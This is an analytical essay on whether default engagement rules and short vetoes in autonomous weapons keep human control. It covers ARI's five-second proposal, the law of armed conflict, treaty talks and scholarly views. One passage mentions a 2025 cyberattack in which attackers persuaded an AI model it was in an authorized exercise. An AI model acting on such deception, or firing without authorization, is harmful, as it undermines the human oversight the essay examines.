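Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It argues that an operator with less time can only rubber-stamp what the machine proposes. Operational commanders could waive the minimum, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

The exemption is hard to avoid. In the example of a drone approaching a base at 100 m/s, an operator has exactly 5 seconds to respond. Without an exemption or a waiver, the defenders could not lawfully let a weapon engage any faster target on its own, however clearly hostile the target was. But the exemption also excludes the cases in which timeouts are most common, so the minimum would mainly apply to attacks on ground targets, where an operator often has a minute or more and 5 seconds is a modest requirement.

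A five-second minimum wait doesn't determine whether the weapon fires if the operator hasn't responded by the end of it. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the norm and fully autonomous engagement an exception for particular missions. That suggests holding fire, because a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. However, the minimum wait applies before an autonomous engagement, which by definition doesn't need human approval. For those missions, the five seconds look more like a veto period, after which the weapon may fire.

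With the response times in the worked example, about 66 of 100 requests would still be unanswered after five seconds. A manufacturer could add a five-second countdown to a weapon that engages by default, comply with the minimum, and sell a system that carried out about two-thirds of its attacks without an answer. Operators might respond faster if they knew about the countdown, but the law wouldn't require them to respond at all.

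Congress would also have to decide what starts the countdown. If the link is down, five seconds can pass without anyone seeing the request, so the count should begin only when the operator's console confirms that it has displayed the target. If ten requests arrive at once, each with a five-second limit, the operator has half a second for each, far too little for the judgment that ARI wants to protect.

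A more effective rule for ground attacks would prohibit firing at a person or vehicle that no operator has selected, however long the operator has been silent. A minimum time would then matter less, because a timeout could no longer cause an attack. Some launchers would escape as a result, and an enemy could protect its launchers by jamming. A commander who regularly used the waiver to prevent such escapes would weaken either rule.

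ARI's other main proposal could help even if the five-second minimum failed. It would require weapons with AI to pass a certification before the Pentagon signs a contract, with a standard document that reports known failure modes and suitable uses. That document could also state what the weapon does by default when a request goes unseen, an answer comes late or the link is dead. This would add a few lines and give a buyer more information than a promise of human oversight.

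### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies alongside American policy and any new statute, whether a human or a timer triggers the shot. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is the fullest statement of that law's rules on attacks. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The protocol's definition of "attack" includes violence in defence, so these rules apply to an air defence battery even when the enemy fired first.

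*Distinction* requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It protects an airliner, but mistakenly shooting down a friendly fighter does not breach it. The law therefore does not directly address the two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, and a default that complies with it could still endanger allied pilots.

The rule on *precautions* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. What is feasible depends on the time available, so the law doesn't require a second opinion in an engagement that lasts nine seconds. For operations at sea and in the air, the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions", which some lawyers consider slightly less demanding. A commander who sets a default days beforehand has much more time than the operator, so it may be feasible to check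 airline routes, narrow the area a rule covers and supply the right identification codes.

If the weapon fires because nobody answered, much of the duty to take precautions falls on the people who chose the default and switched it on. They must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This judgment is easier for a missile approaching a ship in open water than for a vehicle in a street, where the number of bystanders can change before the request times out.

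A third duty is to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This duty is difficult to meet if the operator has stopped watching. It is a reason to prefer weapons that an operator can abort in flight and to keep the operator informed after launch. It doesn't forbid weapons that can't be recalled, but their users have to take more care beforehand.

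The rules on doubt are the most relevant to an unanswered request. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. A similar presumption covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the rule about persons applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment, and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

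Whether an unanswered request indicates doubt about a target depends on which targets the system refers to a human. If it refers every target, the request may concern an obvious missile. If it refers only targets that its software can't classify with confidence, a timeout leaves that doubt unresolved, and firing at a person would be very hard to reconcile with the presumption of civilian status. Designers therefore need to consider the reason the system requested approval as well as the reason for the timeout.

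The law acts as a constraint on the expected-cost calculation. A commander can't lawfully fire at a vehicle that is probably carrying civilians, however valuable the base is. But the law doesn't set a percentage at which doubt ends, so it can't supply the calculation's threshold.

### Negotiations over a treaty

Many governments want a treaty specifically about autonomous weapons. They have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 states parties. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that governments at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, agreed that a group of experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They didn't agree to negotiate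 a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026.

About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relied on Reuters reporting. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Her description of the mandate is reasonable, but the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can oppose them again in 2028.

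The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted the outcome. Anews reported that the ICRC wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and restrictions on the rest. The ICRC pointed out that, a month earlier, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

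In 2021, the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting other autonomous weapons. Under the ban, a weapon would have to hold fire if an operator didn't answer a request to attack a person. Missile defences would instead face limits on their targets, duration, area and scale of use, and would need human supervision that allows "timely intervention and deactivation". A veto that expires before a person can understand the request would fail that standard, but a battery that engages missiles by default could meet it if the crew had time to stop the shot.

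Any treaty's reach will depend partly on how it defines an autonomous weapon. If the definition covers only weapons that operate without human involvement, a government could argue that an operator with a two-second veto keeps a weapon outside the treaty. The American directive avoids this problem because it counts weapons under veto control as autonomous. Although the United States opposes the treaty that many other states want, its definition would be a good one for the experts to borrow.

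## Arguments over whether a default preserves human control

Legal texts mostly leave open what counts as human control, so a government that says a two-second veto preserves it is making a claim about what control means. Four views are common. Some argue that a commander who approved a rule beforehand has already made the decision. Critics of short vetoes reply that a person who can't use a veto doesn't control the weapon. Others want an unanswered request always to count as a refusal, and a fourth group wants the default to depend on the target, whether the result can be undone, and the system's confidence in its identification.

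### Deciding in advance

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes one of the fullest recent cases for early control. He considers control meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" what a system does. People can do this as designers and testers, operators, or supervisors, but if they do less in one role, they must do more in another. One of his examples is the Army's gun for shooting down rockets and mortar bombs. In fully autonomous mode, the gun applies criteria that engineers wrote after studying what incoming rounds look like. On this view, humans made the targeting decision when they wrote those criteria.

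DiNapoli compares this to a father walking towards a busy road with two four-year-olds. The father trusts his own child to stop at the end of the path because he has spent years teaching her to, but he stays ready to grab the neighbour's child.

The argument that a default preserves human control works only if the commander meant the default to cover this kind of target, set it recently enough, and would still want it in the present situation. A landmine meets none of these conditions. A soldier chose to lay it, but it explodes under anyone heavy enough, may stay live for decades, and can't detect that the war has ended, so few people would say that the soldier controls whom it kills.

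How specific a rule is depends on how often it matches things it was not meant to cover. Suppose 200 friendly and civilian aircraft cross a battery's area each day. If one flight in 1,000 matches the rule for hostile missiles, the rule will cover an innocent aircraft about every five days. If one in 100,000 matches, this will happen about every 500 days. A commander who approves the rule without seeing either figure has decided much less than one who knows the first figure and accepts that risk.

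Bode and Watts (2021) explain in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, that a narrow target profile lets real missiles through, such as one flying slightly slower than expected. Engineers therefore write broader rules that cover a range of speeds and angles. In 2003, a British Tornado aircraft fit the profile programmed into the Patriot system.

Rules also go out of date, faster in some places than in others. If something important about the airspace changes every 12 hours on average, at random times, the chance that nothing has changed is 92% after one hour, 61% after six and 14% after a day. A day-old rule may be fine over empty ocean but is much less reliable near an airport. Besides giving the rule an expiry time, the commander can list the facts it depends on, such as the airspace being closed, and have each new shift confirm them.

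Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), criticised the Dutch version of this argument, which places human control mainly in the planning and launch of an attack. They called it "deeply problematic" if it leaves a weapon unrestrained after launch, especially among civilians. This objection is fair for a munition that searches for vehicles in a town, but much weaker for a gun that fires only at mortar bombs.

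One of DiNapoli's own hypothetical cases may be harder to reconcile with his view. An armed Reaper drone, programmed to obey the law of armed conflict, follows enemy fighters along a crowded street. It waits until they turn into a quieter street and fires, killing several civilians nearby. The strike may well be lawful, but one block later the fighters would have reached a clearing with no civilians. DiNapoli uses the case to argue that humans must stay involved, because a person might have chosen to wait. Engineers could program the drone to wait if there is a clearing ahead, but someone would have to anticipate that case and every similar one.

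### A veto that nobody can use

DiNapoli compares four definitions of meaningful human control, from ICRAC, CNAS, the British campaign group Article 36 and the ICRC. All but the CNAS definition require an ability to intervene. He rejects this requirement, partly because many countries already use defensive weapons that leave little or no time to intervene.

Bode and Watts see that practice as the problem. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined the human role in several shootdowns, including those by Patriot. They concluded that decades of automating tasks had made a very small human role seem acceptable, without much public debate. If they are right, existing practice shows what governments will tolerate, but it can't establish whether the crews are in control.

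Bode and Watts describe the operator's remaining job as "minimal but impossibly complex". A Patriot operator in automatic mode has only a few seconds to veto a shot. In their view, meaningful control requires the operator to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know what is happening in the area, and be able to question the machine's choice and abort the shot. A weapon with a five-second veto may provide only the ability to abort, leaving the operator without the knowledge to decide when to use it.

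Hawley similarly argued that a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice. For about 20 years, he wrote, systems like Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the requirement, and people claimed to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the console. If he is right, whether a crew has a real veto can depend on its training, even when the console is the same.

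Hawley also had doubts about better training as a remedy. Before 2003, crews learned rote drills, which left them almost as bad as the software at handling unusual situations. The Army later added incidents like the 2003 shootdowns to its courses but didn't make the courses much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training would be. He thought it was, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

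Bode and Watts overstate their case in one respect when they argue that at machine speed a requirement for human approval becomes, in effect, a time-limited veto. However fast the engagement, if the operator doesn't respond, the weapon holds fire under an approval requirement but fires under a time-limited veto. Their claim is true only of an operator who approves everything by reflex, since only a refusal would then change the outcome. They also concentrated on shootdowns, so their cases include vetoes that failed but not vetoes that worked.

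DiNapoli would answer that a person can control a system without controlling each result. Someone supervising a swarm of drones can't follow every drone, but can correct the swarm when reports show that it is going wrong. He compares this to making popcorn in a microwave, where nobody controls the individual kernels but anyone can stop the oven when they start to burn. The comparison holds if early mistakes do little harm, as when a gun fires a burst at a harmless object over open desert, but not if the first mistake is shooting down an airliner.

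### Who answers for a shot that nobody approved

A person whose veto is useless can still be blamed for the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents with automated systems in which people held someone responsible despite that person's having little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the human absorbs the blame. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

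DiNapoli gives the example of the American destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to the press account DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system had faced any known consequences.

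The record for air defence is more mixed. Investigators largely cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado, but Iran put most of the blame for Flight PS752 on one operator. Defaulting to engagement probably increases the risk that an operator is blamed, because investigators can always point out that the operator had a button to stop the engagement and didn't press it.

DiNapoli proposes that responsibility should follow control. In his example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, but it kills a civilian instead. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the designers and testers may be mainly responsible. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and the commander didn't know, the fault may lie with whoever trained the operators. The same approach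 works when a request for human approval times out.

| Why nobody answered | Who could most easily have prevented it | Record that would show this |
|---|---|---|
| The operator saw the request, had time and did nothing | The operator | When the operator acknowledged the request |
| The operator was busy with other requests | The commander who set the crew's size and workload | Number of requests open at the time |
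| The window was too short for anyone | The commander who chose the mode and the officials who approved it | Length of the window and normal response times |
| The request never reached the screen | The people who built or maintained the link | Confirmation from the console, or its absence |

Several of these may be true at once, and each person can then blame another. DiNapoli believes accountability follows naturally if humans had control, but he concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to determine in practice and depends on good records. It would help if the rule itself named the officer who answers for any shot fired under it at a timeout. That officer would have a strong reason to ask how many airliners meet the rule's criteria. Engineers who gave the officer false figures would still be responsible for that.

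### Silence as refusal

Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, argued in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a weapon without authorization should stop. If a system acts by default and finishes before a human can intervene, he wrote, it has in practice acted "without authority". The commander must then answer for the result of a decision they never made. He proposed that the system pause for a limited time before any high-stakes action and abort if authorization hasn't arrived.

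He would put this check outside the AI system, preferably with part of it in hardware. He cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. An enemy who can deceive a weapon's software about a target may also be able to deceive it about what it is allowed to do. A separate lock makes sense under any of these views, because a default of holding fire does little if the launcher can still fire.

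Oktenli's claim about authority is too broad if it includes pre-authorized rules. A commander who tells a battery to fire at any ballistic missile tonight has given it authority, even if nobody has time to confirm each shot. His detailed proposal is narrower. It would let systems act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, but require explicit human approval for strikes that risk irreversible harm, such as one by a loitering munition near a protected civilian site. His argument is convincing for such strikes, because an attacker who aborts usually loses an opportunity, while firing may kill bystanders.

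Holding fire against an inbound missile is also irreversible. Suppose 12 missiles approach a ship within a minute and its only operator needs 8 seconds to judge each one. The operator can answer seven requests, and the other five time out. If each missile that gets through has a 50% chance of hitting, a default of hold leads to an average of 2.5 hits, even if the operator makes no mistakes. Jovana Davidovic, writing in War on the Rocks in 2022, gave ship self-defence as an example of a task that a system may do better without a human in the loop. She also warned that an illusion of control can distract people from other ways to make AI weapons safer.

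Someone who favours holding fire could reply that killing the wrong people is worse than failing to save the right ones. Many people believe this, and it is a good reason to demand more certainty before firing. It doesn't justify always holding fire, no matter how certain the threat is, especially for a commander responsible for the sailors on board.

A default of hold may also change how operators answer. A crew with ten requests and 20 s could check two properly at 8 s each and let the other eight time out, or it could approve all ten at 2 s each without checking any properly. A crew that fears incoming missiles more than mistaken engagements will probably approve all ten, and the record will then show ten human decisions and no timeouts. No experiment has measured the size of this effect, but the airline pilots who let faulty actions through under time pressure give some reason to expect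 it.

Commanders have a similar incentive to delegate authority to whoever can answer fastest, even if that person has little experience. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire at the Tornado. If delegation goes far enough, the weapon still holds fire at a timeout, but timeouts become rare because someone who knows very little always approves the request.

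### A different default for each kind of target

One compromise is to vary the default with the situation, since holding fire may be right near a hospital but wrong when a missile is incoming. Amoroso and Tamburrini objected to any single standard of control for both attacks in populated areas and defence against rockets. They thought milder forms of control might be enough for some defensive weapons and for others used in very limited environments.

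This fits the cost threshold, which is low for rockets and high for vehicles, but there is also a moral reason for it. DiNapoli argues that humans must take part in war so that one side can recognise the humanity of the other. He also applies his standard of control to missile defence, but this reason is barely relevant to a mortar bomb, which has nobody inside. It is highly relevant to a person on foot or a crewed aircraft, even if the system has classified the target correctly.

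Confidence is harder to build into a default than target type is, because it can change several times in one engagement. In a second 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli imagines a loitering munition whose commander has authorized it to attack within certain limits. The munition loses its data link and satellite navigation, and its software correctly withdraws permission to fire. A few seconds later the link flickers back. If the software restores full permission at once, the munition may fire based on a single clean signal.

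Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon should lose permission as soon as a required condition fails, and regain it only after good data has persisted for a while, an independent source has confirmed the data, or an operator has given fresh approval. Engineers use the same principle, called hysteresis, in thermostats, which would otherwise switch a heater on and off constantly around one temperature. Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence behind it, so that the permission lapses if the target track, the navigation data or the software version changes before the shot.

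Suppose an enemy jams the munition for one second in every five. If permission returns as soon as the data looks clean, the munition is allowed to fire during 80% of the attack, often just after the enemy has interfered with its sensors. If permission requires ten straight seconds of clean data, the munition can never fire during the attack. The ten-second rule is safer for people on the ground, but it lets the enemy disable the weapon by jamming it only a fifth of the time.

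Oktenli anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that an enemy may jam continuously to create a sanctuary, but answers that giving a weapon full authority on bad evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". After the weapon loses permission to fire, he would let it keep navigating, tracking and reporting, and attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed. These measures are sensible, but slow recovery still makes intermittent jamming more effective.

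He would let the recovery time vary by weapon. A ten-second wait might be reasonable for a munition near civilians, but a ship's crew with nine seconds to stop a missile would in effect have no automatic defence after any interruption. The ship needs a much shorter recovery time, or a second sensor that the same jammer can't affect.

Varying the default by target category also gives a lot of power to whoever defines the categories. If software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, it selects the wrong default, so the error removes the protection that was supposed to catch it. One precaution is to apply the stricter default whenever both categories remain plausible. Another is to define the looser category by a feature that is hard to get wrong, such as very high speed.

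Engineers choose the measurements, commanders choose the limits and lawyers review both, but airline passengers and people living near a base have no direct say. A unit that fears attack will tend to widen the category that lets it fire. Oktenli wants legal and operational reviewers to see what each permission depends on before a weapon enters service. Bode and Watts would go further and open current practice to public scrutiny and write their conditions for human control into international law. Publishing exact limits would help an enemy design missiles to avoid them, so outside reviewers with security clearance may be a better check on the details. Governments could still publish the broad categories and say who approved them.

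### Whether to keep talking about the loop

DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to stop describing humans as "in the loop" or "on the loop". He argues that which label applies depends on where someone draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the car's speed and distance from other traffic. He also objects that the labels set no standard for what the human does. A person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on is as much in the loop as one who studies the target. Finally, he says the labels draw attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the system.

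Writers on air defence disagree about how to label a weapon that needs human approval to fire. Scharre and Horowitz describe the human as "in the loop" if the weapon waits for approval, whereas Bode and Watts describe the human as "on the loop" if a program selects the target and then needs approval. The same weapon can therefore have either label, although it holds fire at a timeout whichever label is used. A buyer would learn more from a sentence such as "fires after 8 s unless the operator objects" than from either label.

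DiNapoli's replacement has a similar weakness, since "understand and shape" sets no minimum either. He also doesn't say how to weigh his three roles against each other, so it isn't clear how many hours of testing could make up for shortening the veto window by one second. He regards the vagueness as a strength and compares it to the "reasonable person" standard, which courts use to judge negligence. But courts have given that standard much of its meaning through many public cases. Few engagements reach a court, and armed forces keep many of the details secret, so a standard for weapons may never become as clear.

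### Measuring control

Armed forces could settle much of this dispute by collecting data, most simply on the share of engagements decided by a timeout. Under approval control, this is the share of requests that expire. Under veto control, silence may mean that the operator agreed or that no one looked, so the figure is useful only if operators acknowledge each target they have looked at. Suppose two batteries each fire 100 times without a veto, and operators acknowledge 85 of the targets at the first and 20 at the second. Both have a human on the loop, but at the second battery 80 shots go ahead without any sign that a person has looked at the target.

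Another useful figure is how often the veto window is longer than the time operators need. If operators need 8 s, and half the windows last 16 s and half last 4 s, operators can use the veto only half the time, even though the average window is 10 s. The short windows probably belong to the fastest and most dangerous targets. Researchers should measure response times with tired crews and several targets at once.

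Exercises can test the veto directly. The organisers could add 20 friendly aircraft that the software wrongly labels as hostile, without telling the crew which they are. A crew that stops 18 of the 20 shots in time has a real veto, while one that stops three hardly has one. Even 20 trials are enough to tell these crews apart, since the plausible range for the share of such shots each would stop is about 68% to 99% for the first and 3% to 38% for the second. Under approval control, the same test would reveal a crew that approves everything to avoid timeouts.

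A pre-authorized rule should be judged by whether the commander would have made the same choice. After an exercise, the commander could watch recordings of targets that timed out and say whether the weapon should have fired. The recordings should show only what was known at the time, not what the targets turned out to be, or hindsight will distort the answers. If the commander agrees with the rule in 49 cases out of 50, the shots can fairly be considered the commander's decisions. If the commander agrees in only 35, the rule is too broad, out of date or badly written.

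Investigators should also ask who can change the default during an attack and how long the change takes. A commander may have the authority to switch every battery to hold, but an order that takes 40 s to reach them is no help in a 10 s engagement. A timed drill would be a simple way to measure this delay.

Some people will object to a default even if it produces good results. DiNapoli quotes Kathleen Lawand, then head of the ICRC's arms unit, who said that decisions to kill "must remain with humans". Someone who takes this to require a separate human decision about each person will reject a default rule even if the commander agrees with it every time. They may still accept automatic fire at missiles, which narrows the disagreement.

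All of these measures require a log of timeouts. Each entry should record when the request appeared, whether anyone acknowledged it, which default applied, who had set it, what the weapon did, and what the target turned out to be, including targets that were harmless and flew away. Somebody outside the unit should review the entries regularly, because a crew has little reason to report that its weapon fired correctly while nobody was watching.
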